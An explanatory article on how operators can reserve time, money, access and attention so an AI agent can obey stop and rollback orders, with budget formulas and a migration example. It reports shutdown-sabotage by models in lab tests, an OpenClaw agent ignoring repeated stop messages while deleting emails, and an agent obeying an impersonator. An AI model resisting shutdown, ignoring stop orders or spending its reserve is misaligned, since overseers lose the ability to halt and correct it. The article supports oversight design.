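# How an AI agent can keep enough in reserve to obey a stop or rollback order

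## Why stopping an agent takes resources

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, with little supervision. It can run code, move files, send messages and place orders, and it chooses each step based on the previous one. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt report in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that companies already use agents to produce software, conduct business and handle personal errands. An agent's overseer is the person or body entitled to stop it or to have its work undone. This is often the manager or system administrator who started the agent, and sometimes a customer or a public authority.

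An overseer may need to order an agent to stop or to roll back. A stop order requires the agent to cease acting and reach a safe state, in which people can leave the system alone without further harm or expense. A rollback order requires it to undo actions it has already taken and return to an earlier state. To carry out either order, the agent may have to finish or cancel what it has started, copy old data back from storage, pay for refunds and wait while somebody checks the result. An agent that has used up its time, money, computing, storage and claim on people's attention on the task cannot fully comply, even if it is willing. The remedy is to keep a reserve, meaning resources that the agent or its operator holds back from the task to carry out a stop or rollback order. Researchers have written little about such reserves for AI agents, and much of the evidence comes from electricity grids,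 whose operators have held, priced and tested reserves for decades.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, distinguishes an AI model from the program that runs it. The model can only output a request to send an email, for example, and the program that holds the email account sends it. That program is conventional software, so an operator can halt it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs. These measures are quick and take few resources, but more are needed to deal with the state in which they leave everything the agent was working on.

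### When cutting the power is not a safe stop

Engineers faced this problem long before AI. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which Perez cites, distinguishes a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, from a category 1 stop, a controlled stop that uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it. A saw blade or a loaded hoist may need its motor to bring it to rest, and a machine that has already lost power cannot make a category 1 stop.

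Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, which differ considerably in what they require of the people who carry them out. The simple stop is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone can press it, and doing so is generally safe. An abrupt halt can still throw riders forward, so operators ordinarily use a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually.

Shutting down a chemical plant safely takes staff and equipment. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an operator who simply switches it off may cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut it down in a set order, following written procedures, with automatic valves, relief valves and physical containment as backup. Under American workplace safety law, a federal court that halts an operation because it puts workers in imminent danger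 may not bar the people needed to end the work "in a safe and orderly manner".

A train that stops on a railway endangers the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required the rear guard of a stopped train to walk back along the line and lay detonators, small charges that explode as a warning when a wheel passes over them. He had to go at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. Stopping therefore required a spare crew member, a stock of detonators and enough time for the walk. As trains got faster, the guard had to walk farther, and the method eventually became impractical. Railways turned instead to radio, lineside telephones and wire clips that set the signals to danger.

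Some systems need resources to stay stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The parked train was not in a safe state, because it could not stay in place without air pressure from a locomotive that someone could shut off.

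Perez calls the fourth kind distributed, and agentic AI is the example. An operator can intervene at six or more places: the model, the program's connections to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips beneath them and the power supply. Different firms usually control these places, and a halt at one doesn't stop activity at the others. As Perez puts it, "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." If the model provider stops the model, instructions it has already issued may still be carried out. If the deployer (the business using the agent) cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another route. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct events. No halt at any of these places recalls a message, cancels an order or restores a changed record.

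An operator who revokes an agent's credentials also leaves it unable to cancel orders or repair records. Someone else must then do that work, and they need their own reserve of access, money and time.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also tried to measure how often stops happen. The data came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop rules for classifying incidents. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently classified the remaining 1,400, and Perez settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. The AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, which left 1,213 for analysis.

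Nothing stopped the system in 972 of those, about 80%. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers made the rest.

For the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez asked what had been lacking. In 340 of them a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632 a stop was possible but absent, and the missing piece was either the authority to order one or a technology that nobody had built. The balance between the two shifts with the autonomy of the system:

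| Kind of system | Authority was missing | Technology was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that do not act on their own | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

The last row is the most relevant to agents, but the evidence behind it is limited. Of the 30 cases, 15 involve vehicles, 8 involve robots and only 6 involve software agents. The breakdown was exploratory, and the coding of autonomy was among the least reliable. A catalogue of harms also tends to miss systems that somebody stopped in time. Perez did not look for exhausted budgets, and had no separate code for an agent that had a working stop procedure but no money left to carry it out. In a typical "technical" case, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol, because the hazard detection that would have halted it did not yet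 exist. The figures give some support to the view that, with agents, the ability to stop is scarcer than the right to do so, but they don't show how often a shortage of resources is the reason.

Perez's main proposal is a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent. The word "maintain" implies that this capacity can lapse. Each party that controls a point where the agent can be halted would have to keep a working means of interruption there and use it when ordered. A plan would bind all of these parties before the agent goes into service. Because some stops will still fail, Perez also wants the law to delay certain irreversible actions, and wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them. Perez does not specify how much time, money or staff each party should set aside.

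### The legal requirement of a safe state

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule. Its Article 14(4)(e) requires the makers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt those systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" with which the system can "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez observes that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system reaches one. The Act also does not address whether the system will still have the means to complete the procedure.

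The article does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but on 8 July legislators adopted an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

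Even then, many agents will fall outside the rule. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether they are high-risk depends on their intended use, such as the administration of justice or access to education. They also doubt that the rule suits agents, because a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and an agent that takes irreversible actions may not have one. No reserve can remove this limit, since money held back can pay for a refund but cannot undo the disclosure of a confidential message.

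### Willingness and capacity

Most research on stopping AI systems is about whether the system will cooperate, not whether it has the resources to stop. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford University introduced the term "corrigible" for an AI system that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite having reasons to resist (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014). It has those reasons because a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run.

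*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) lists the requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it must preserve their ability to correct it. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the breakage. The paper then looks for a utility function (a numerical score that the agent tries to maximise) that would make the agent shut down safely when a button is pressed, without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the press. None of the candidates met all the requirements, and the paper leaves the problem open.

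An agent could satisfy all these conditions and still be unable to comply. Perez describes a trading agent that sells off its owner's portfolio faster than the owner can read the confirmations. If the owner then orders a rollback, even a perfectly obedient agent has to buy the old holdings back at current prices and pay the fees. If it has already put the proceeds into something it cannot sell until next week, it has to wait, and prices may move in the meantime.

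In laboratory tests, some models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and a larger budget would not have made them comply. An agent that is too willing to obey can also do damage. In one documented case that Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

This section is about an agent's capacity to stop, which is related to its willingness to stop. Perez discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Alessio Benavoli and colleagues to rank the stop command above every other objective an agent has. As stated, the proposal works only if the surrounding infrastructure can manage the transition to a safe state, so even a solution to the problem of willingness assumes the capacity to stop. The requirement that an agent repair a broken shutdown button is also relevant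 to capacity. If a stop depends on money for refunds or space for a backup, an agent that spends the money or fills the space has disabled the stop about as effectively as one that cuts a wire. Applying the requirement to budgets is an inference that Soares does not make.

### How electricity grids hold capacity back

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators must supply as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. The grid's frequency reflects this balance, and operators keep it close to 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When a large power station fails suddenly, the remaining generators have to carry its load, which slows their turbines and lowers the frequency within seconds. If the frequency falls far enough, automatic equipment disconnects customers to restore the balance. If that fails, more generators may shut down automatically to avoid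 damage, and a blackout can spread.

Many power stations take hours to start from cold, so grid operators pay some generators to run below full output. A unit that could produce 500 megawatts but is running at 450 has 50 megawatts of unused capacity, called headroom. Engineers call the sudden event a contingency, and the capacity held back for it is the grid's reserve. Operators usually keep at least enough reserve to cover the worst loss that one event can cause, and they pay for it even though they barely use it on most days.

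The comparison between power grids and agents is an inference, since grid engineers did not design their reserve rules with software in mind. It is useful because both raise very similar practical questions: how much to hold back for an event that may not happen this year, who should pay for it, and how to tell whether the reserve will be available when needed. Grid operators have had to answer these questions with large sums at stake, and the consequences of their mistakes are on the public record.

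An agent's reserve differs from a power grid's in several ways. A megawatt from one generator can generally replace a megawatt from another, but spare storage cannot replace an engineer who is awake and knows the system. A grid operator can continuously read the balance between supply and demand from the grid's frequency. An agent's operator has no such gauge and may not notice a shortfall until a stop or rollback order arrives. The most serious difference is that an agent chooses its own next step and can plan around its operator, while a generator cannot. The company that owns the generator may plan around the grid operator, but grid rules include payments and penalties to discourage this. An agent may come to treat the money set aside for a rollback as money available for the task, and it may be the only source of information about how much is left.

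## List what a stop or a rollback would use up

Before deciding how much an agent should hold back, its operator needs a list of what each order would use up. A practical way to make one is to write out the steps for carrying out the order, in enough detail for a colleague to follow, and note what each step needs. Some needs add up, such as refunds paid from the same account, so the operator enters an amount for each and sums them. Others, such as a working password, only have to be in place when the order arrives, so the operator enters a condition to check.

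In an invented example, a company has an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one, with a budget of $1,000 and a deadline of 10 hours. The agent moves the records in batches, using copying jobs that together cost $40 an hour. If the overseer orders a stop, the jobs need 15 minutes to finish the records they are writing and close down, because cutting them off would leave some records half in each database. Those 15 minutes cost $10. If the overseer orders a rollback, the agent has to put back every batch it has moved, which costs $2 and takes 3 minutes per batch.

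### What happens when each resource runs out

If the company needs the new database at the end of the tenth hour and the agent keeps copying until then, the jobs have no time to close down, and the overseer must either miss the deadline or cut the jobs off. Other people's deadlines matter too. For example, a hotel may refund a booking until the evening before and charge the full price afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes labelling agents' tools by how far someone can reverse their effects, with a field for the "undo window", the period in which reversal is possible.

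Money pays for refunds, cancellation fees and the machines that carry out the rollback. An agent without enough of it may have to leave the rollback unfinished. An agent may also have spent its budget on a failed task and still have changes to undo. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of the economics of AI programming, cites a benchmark of long coding tasks on which the average run used 27.2 million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge for AI models). None of the configurations tested succeeded on more than 30% of first attempts.

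A rollback is also a computing job that competes for machines with whatever else is running. If the AI model has to plan the rollback, the agent must call the model again, and providers commonly limit how many calls a customer can make in a given period. An agent that has reached its limit can't call the model, even with money left in the account. The operator can reduce this dependence by preparing a script that undoes the work without the model.

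Robots need energy to stop safely. A delivery drone has to fly somewhere and land, and a robot carrying a load has to put it down. If the battery is too low for that, the only way left to stop may be to switch off the motors, and then the drone may fall or the robot may drop its load. The train parked at Lac-Mégantic similarly depended on a running locomotive to stay stopped.

Storage holds the checkpoints, which are saved copies of earlier states to which the system can return. When it fills up, an agent may be able to keep changing records without saving the old versions, and the task may show no sign of a problem. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme therefore requires the system to confirm that the copy has been saved before the agent acts. If the copy fails, the scheme treats the action as harder to reverse. Checkpoints also slow the work, and they are useless if the agent deletes them or cannot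 reach them.

Valid credentials are easy to overlook because they cost almost nothing. An operator may give the agent access to the old database for the 10 hours the task lasts, then order a rollback after that access expires. The agent then has the money and the saved records but no permission to write them back. Permanent access would avoid this but create a different risk: *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. A separate credential that lasts longer but only permits restoring saved records would reduce both problems.

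The model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, is also limited. It holds the model's instructions, the conversation so far and any tool results. When it fills up, the program around the model usually condenses the older text into a summary. This is called compaction, and it can lose details. To roll back, an agent needs to know what it did and in what order. If the summary omits some of this, the agent has to read its logs again, which takes up more of the window. Compaction can also remove an instruction from the overseer.

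### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, an agent used by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, apparently lost an instruction in this way, and she could not stop it from her phone. The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue had used it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, according to posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote.

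The agent began deleting. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, describes the screenshot Yue published. One of the agent's commands had a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 in the evening Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue, who wrote that it was like defusing a bomb, ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended its processes.

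Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it "attempted" to delete them. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", and Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, took this as a warning to less expert users. Yue's explanation of the cause may be incomplete. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings, and said she might have missed something.

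Afterwards the agent apologised and saved the approval requirement as a permanent rule in a memory file whose contents survive compaction, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains. If the instruction had been there from the start, the agent would have been much less likely to lose it when its context window filled up.

The software's code suggests that the stop messages failed because of their wording. If a message consists only of a recognised stop phrase, OpenClaw's program aborts the run itself, without relying on the model's judgement. Before a change made soon after the incident, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the program recognised only the typed command "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. None of Yue's messages matched one of these exactly. The change added "stop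 openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the release notes, OpenClaw (2026), also list "do not do that". The program now recognises all three orders that Yue typed.

Her messages therefore probably reached the model as ordinary conversation, though this is an inference from the code. In the current version, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, an ordinary message sent during a run takes effect only at the model's next turn, and then only as guidance. According to the same page, users should ask the agent to end any background processes it has started, so that part of a stop still depends on a model that is working and follows the request.

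Yue was connected to the agent the whole time and her messages appeared in the chat, but she had no message that the program would treat as a stop order. She was able to end the run because she could reach the computer on foot, which would not be true of a rented server in a data centre. An inventory entry for the channel should therefore name the device from which the overseer can stop the agent, the exact command, and a second route in case the first fails.

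The case also shows how much a stop can depend on one person's attention. Somebody has to notice the problem, decide what to do and check the result. A rollback takes more attention than a stop because a person has to confirm that the restored state is correct, and if the only engineer who understands the old database is asleep, that check has to wait. Bhati reports that at Google, the author of an average code change spends about 60 minutes actively guiding it from the request for review to final submission. That figure is for ordinary changes, and checking an emergency rollback could take more or less time.

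### Which actions an agent can undo

What a rollback would use up depends on what the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent.

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | The cost of the inverse, typically small |
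| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a later action can produce an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | Always more than zero |
| Irreversible | Has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of a file | No payment is enough |

Zhai and colleagues argue that once the agent has taken a compensable action that the overseer wants undone, no planning method can avoid using resources to undo it. The operator can reduce the resources needed only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the result is only as reliable as the classification of each action.

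They also propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If six of an agent's eight tools fall into these classes, the ratio is 0.75. They then calculate a minimum for the expected number of costly actions in a run by multiplying the number of actions by one minus the ratio. For this agent, the minimum would be 25 in a run of 100 actions. That minimum doesn't follow without an assumption about how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with one payment tool among eight might use it for most of its actions or never use it. For an inventory, counting the actions taken is more useful than counting the tools.

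Zhai and colleagues leave out the time and tokens a run has already used because nobody can recover them. That is reasonable for choosing between two ways of undoing the work, but a reserve calculation must include them, since money already spent can't go toward refunds. A compensable booking is irreversible in practice if the agent can't pay the cancellation fee.

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme depends more on circumstances and has five levels. R0 covers calls that only read, and R1 covers changes that someone can restore exactly. R2 allows a limited difference that the responsible person accepts. R3 is the default for destructive operations within a closed system. R4 covers calls that deliver content to outsiders and calls that the classifier does not recognise.

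In their account, exact restoration has three requirements. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An operator can meet the first two by setting aside storage and access. The third depends on the stop arriving before anyone reads the message.

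The two schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4, because the recipient may already have read it. If the email gave the wrong meeting time, a correction is normally enough and uses a small, predictable amount of the reserve. If it revealed a customer's medical history, R4 is the right label, and the inventory should list the action as one that no reserve covers. The agent's action in Yue's case may have been reversible. If it only moved messages to the trash, as its notes suggest, she could have restored them until the mail service emptied the trash.

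Waghmare and Sufi also applied their labels to 536 tools that real software offers to AI agents. They placed 333 in R0. The other 203 can change something, and they placed 115 of those (about 57%) in R4. These are draft labels based on the broadest effect each tool can have, so an R4 tool may often do something harmless. One of the two researchers then rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and 6 were lower. The labels are too uncertain to give a rate of irreversible actions.

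Their recovery tests are more directly useful for the database example. The researchers edited a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the saved copy. This returned the file to its original state but erased the second writer's work. A procedure that compared the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look just as it had before the agent acted, but also erased a row somebody had added later.

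The migration agent could cause the same problem. If a customer changes an address after the agent has moved the record, putting the old record back would erase the new address, so the rollback has to find and preserve such changes. The example's 3 minutes per batch is enough only if this is easy. In a real system, each batch could take longer to roll back the longer the overseer waits.

### Compensating actions and sagas

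Zhai and colleagues trace the saga pattern, a database method for undoing long jobs, to 1987 work by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. The pattern divides a job into steps that take effect one at a time, and pairs each step with a compensating action that can later cancel its effect. If the job fails after the third step, the system runs the third compensating action, then the second, then the first.

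The order of the undo steps matters because later steps in the original work often rely on earlier ones. Suppose the migration agent, for each batch, copies the records to the new database, points the company's website to the new copy and then locks the old one. To reverse this, it must unlock the old copy, point the website back to it and only then delete the new copy. If it deleted the new copy first, the website would have no customer records to read.

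SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng, applies the pattern to AI agents. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it writes the compensating actions while it builds the plan, saves checkpoints, and runs the compensating actions in reverse order if the work fails. Preparing them early helps with the inventory because the operator can estimate what each reversal would use up before the agent takes the step. The agent also doesn't have to devise a rollback when its context window is full or its deadline is close. *POLAR* also describes STRATUS, which instead has a separate undo agent that keeps a running list of the actions taken.

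Compensating actions can fail, for example because a refund service is offline or the agent's access has expired. POLAR, the safety check that Kang and colleagues propose, gives a planned reversal the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step makes the whole score zero. The same reasoning applies to an inventory of resources, because spare money cannot make up for an invalid password.

Kang and colleagues also tested an adaptation of SagaLLM's method on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. They compared it with agents that had no safety check, using six AI models in each setting. The adaptation raised the average task score in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and setting and lowered it in 11. The score measures success at the task, not how well the method undoes mistakes or how much the undoing uses up.

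There is little published evidence on how much a rollback uses up. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memory or other records between sessions. Only 27, about 6%, offered any mechanism for rolling back decisions that such records had affected, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corrupted records succeeded or what resources it took. Ding and colleagues describe these counts as estimates for the works they selected, not for the whole field. But their search deliberately included work on rollback, so its rarity probably isn't a result of looking only at papers about memory. Operators will generally have to measure what a rollback uses up on the system in question.

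### The bill for 40 batches

Suppose the migration agent has moved 40 batches when the overseer discovers that it has been corrupting names with accents. At $2 and 3 minutes each, reversing all 40 batches costs $80 and takes 2 hours. If the jobs are still running, halting them first adds $10 and 15 minutes. The full inventory at that point follows. It omits battery energy, which this agent does not need.

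| Resource | To stop | To roll back 40 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Money | $10 | $80 |
| Computing | Machines to finish the current records | Machines to write the old records back |
| Context window | None, if the stop command bypasses the model | Room to work through the list of moved batches |
| Storage | Space for the final logs | A saved copy of every moved batch |
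| Credentials | Permission to halt the copying jobs | Permission to write to the old database |
| Channel to the overseer | A tested stop command and a second route | A way to give the order and report the result |
| Human attention | Someone to confirm that the jobs have ended | Someone to check the restored records |

The overseer may not need to reverse everything. If the fault began with batch 31, the agent can leave the first 30 in place and reverse the last 10, for $20 and 30 minutes. Zhai and colleagues propose a general rule for an agent whose user changes the instructions partway through. The agent finds the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new instructions and returns to just before it. They prove that this is the cheapest choice if going further back never reduces the cost of compensation or the amount of discarded work. In simulated tasks, the rule produced results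 about as good as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The rule helps only if the agent's records show where the fault began. An operator drawing up the inventory beforehand cannot assume that the fault will come late.

A stop takes $10 and 15 minutes for as long as the agent runs the same jobs, but a rollback takes more with every batch. It needs $2 and 3 minutes after one batch, and $80 and 2 hours after 40. That is 8% of the original $1,000 but 20% of the original 10 hours, so on this task the agent is likely to run short of time before it runs short of money. In practice the increase may be less even, with a jump when a refund period ends or customers start editing the moved records. Each batch also uses up some of the money and time left for a rollback, so an inventory made at the start of the task is soon out of date, and the agent's operator has to update it after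 each batch.

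## Write the reserve into the agent's budget

An inventory lists how much a stop or rollback would take, but it does not keep the agent from using that amount on the task. To prevent this, the operator has to write the reserve into the rule that limits what the agent can use, because most such rules limit only the total.

### What an ordinary spending cap leaves for the stop

Operators use spending caps mainly to prevent runaway bills. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with no budget limit or stop condition, in which two of four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The paper also compares eight popular frameworks for building agents, all of which let the operator set a maximum number of steps and a time limit. It proposes adding a budget for each resource and ending the run when any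 of them runs out.

Docker, a company whose software runs programs in isolated containers, lets users cap an agent's spending, tokens and working time. According to Docker's *Budget* page, a run ends permanently if it crosses any of these limits. The software checks the limits only between the agent's turns, so a turn already under way can push the bill over the cap. One sample message shows a run that has used $0.0312 of a $0.0300 budget. Calls to a model with no listed price do not count towards the money cap. Docker advises users to set the cap a little below the amount they cannot exceed.

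Amazon Web Services' *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking the budget before each call and running these checks outside the agent's own loop, so that nobody can bypass them by manipulating the agent's instructions. It also recommends slowing the agent down as it approaches a limit. This gives the overseer more time to notice a problem, but it doesn't reserve any of the budget for dealing with it.

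Suppose the migration agent has a cap of $1,000, and the check blocks its next call once it has spent that much. The copying jobs are still running and need another $10 to close down properly, so the operator must either exceed the cap or cut them off mid-record. A cap of $990 would leave enough money, but the agent's run would end at that point, so somebody else would have to close the jobs down. A fixed cap also can't adjust as the cost of a rollback grows with every batch.

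Such caps are set as if stopping took no resources, which is an old habit in computing. Foster (2026) observes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that operating systems limit a program from outside and handle its termination as a mere event, with no downside to weigh.

At least one design includes a reserve. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) splits an agent's time limit into working time and a short wind-down, in which the agent writes a note on what it has done so that the next run need not start from nothing. With a limit of 10 minutes and a wind-down of one, the agent works for 9 minutes, and the operator still knows that it can run for at most 10.

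However, the agent gets no wind-down when an operator uses the kill switch, because Bhardwaj and colleagues assume the operator wants the run to stop at once. That assumption is reasonable for an agent editing files in a private folder, where unfinished work harms nobody. But the migration agent needs its reserve when the overseer orders a stop, and this rule would withhold it then.

They also found that their own software did not enforce its time limits properly. A task with a 120-second limit ran for over 300 seconds because the program checked the limit only between attempts. A reserve needs a rule that is enforced during calls as well as between them.

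### What the Airlock checks before each call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such rules. The parties write a contract, a precise list of conditions that must hold at every instant, such as staying within a total budget. The agent works inside the Airlock, a program that holds the passwords and money and is the agent's only route to the outside world.

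To act, the agent sends the Airlock a tool call and a proof that the call respects the contract. The agent writes the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Airlock independently derives what the proof must establish from the contract, a description of everything the tool might do, and the information the agent can currently see. The proof must show that the contract's conditions hold throughout the call, whatever the tool returns and whatever is true of the things the agent cannot see. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the call. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message.

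This gives the agent more freedom than a fixed rule would. In one example, an agent has 2,000 euros to book three nights in hotels. A cap of 600 euros a night would protect the budget, but it would block a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, for a total of 1,900. Under the contract, the agent can book the expensive night by proving that the total stays within 2,000.

Between the agent's calls, the Airlock's controller keeps the contract by itself. It reads the current state, then waits, makes a correction or closes the contract. The controller needs no proof from the agent, so an agent that is bad at proofs may fail to finish its task but does not endanger the shutdown.

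Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for any agent, including a malicious one, if certain assumptions about the surrounding system are true. They supply a version of the framework in Lean. They leave for future research whether agents can find the proofs in time and how much useful work the agents complete.

### A budget rule that includes the stop

One of their appendices applies the framework to an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget and by a deadline. The migration example has the same structure.

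| Symbol | Meaning | Migration example |
|---|---|---|
| B | The whole budget | $1,000 |
| b | The bill so far | Rises during the task |
| r | The most that the running jobs can charge per hour | $40 |
| h | The longest the jobs could still take to shut down | 0.25 hours |
| t | The time now, counted from the start | Rises during the task |
| d | The deadline | 10 hours |

If the controller began a shutdown now, the jobs could go on charging r dollars an hour for h hours, which would add r times h, or rh, to the bill. Two conditions must therefore hold at every instant while the agent works:

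b + rh ≤ B

t + h ≤ d

In the example, rh is 40 × 0.25, or $10. The bill must not exceed $990, and the jobs must not run normally beyond 9.75 hours.

The conditions must also hold during the shutdown, while the bill is still rising, and they do because the time still needed counts down from h. After u hours of shutdown, the bill has risen by at most ru, and the time still needed is at most h − u. The left side of the first condition is then at most b + ru + r(h − u). The ru terms cancel and leave b + rh, which was within the budget when the shutdown began. The clock has also advanced by u, but the time still needed has fallen by at least u, so their sum has not risen.

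For example, if the bill is $990 when the shutdown starts, it is at most $994 after 6 minutes, and the remaining 9 minutes can add at most $6. When the jobs have stopped, r and h are both zero, and the bill is at most $1,000. If h had stayed at 0.25 throughout, the rule would have counted the money spent during the shutdown twice, once in the bill and again in the reserve, and the shutdown would have broken the rule.

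The agent must also keep the reserve intact when it asks for more resources. Suppose the bill is $985 and the agent wants to double the copying jobs, which would raise r to $80. If the larger set of jobs still took 15 minutes to close down, the shutdown would need $20. Since $985 + $20 is more than $1,000, no valid proof exists, and the Airlock rejects the request. With a bill of $975, the agent could make the same request, provided the call cost no more than $5.

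The controller does not watch the bill continuously. If it is going to wait for a further period p before checking again, it must know that the reserve will still be there at the end. The bill may rise by rp in the meantime, so the controller may wait only if

b + r(p + h) ≤ B

t + p + h ≤ d

With checks every half hour, p is 0.5 and r(p + h) is 40 × 0.75, or $30. The controller may wait for the next check only if the bill is at most $970 and the elapsed time is at most 9.25 hours. If the bill is between $970 and $990, the agent has not broken the contract, but the controller cannot leave the jobs running until its next check. If only money is short, the controller stops the jobs but leaves the contract open so the agent can still do work that fits the remaining budget. If time is short, it stops the jobs and closes the contract.

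More frequent checks let the agent use more of its budget. If the controller checked every 6 minutes, it could wait until the bill reached $986. But if a half-hourly check could start up to 6 minutes late, the operator would have to count those minutes as part of the wait, and the limit would fall from $970 to $966.

For a rule this simple, the operator may not need proofs. An ordinary program can do the sums, and a check of the kind AWS recommends could apply the rule before each call. The check would need current values for b, r and h, and the most that the call could use of the budget. Proofs are more useful when a tool can have many effects or when the agent cannot see everything that matters.

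In the appendix, only a shortage of money or time triggers the shutdown. An operator could have the overseer's stop order trigger it too. Because the conditions hold at every instant, the agent would have enough money and time to shut down whenever the order came. The shutdown might still be delayed, since the controller acts only after the agent's current call returns. If the overseer needs a quick stop, the operator must also limit how long a single call can take.

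### Adding the rollback

Ciliberto and colleagues reserve enough for the shutdown but not for undoing the agent's work. An operator can extend their rule with R, the money needed to undo everything the agent has done so far, and V, the time needed. The extension is an inference from their rule and does not appear in their paper:

b + rh + R ≤ B

t + h + V ≤ d

The second condition adds h and V because the copying jobs have to stop before the rollback can begin. After 40 batches, R is $80 and V is 2 hours, so the bill must not exceed $910 and the agent must not work beyond 7.75 hours. The waiting conditions also add h and V.

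| What the rule covers | Highest bill | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| The total only, as in an ordinary cap | $1,000 | 10 hours |
| A stop | $990 | 9.75 hours |
| A stop after a further half-hour wait | $970 | 9.25 hours |
| A stop and a rollback of 40 batches | $910 | 7.75 hours |
| A stop and a rollback after a further half-hour wait | $890 | 7.25 hours |

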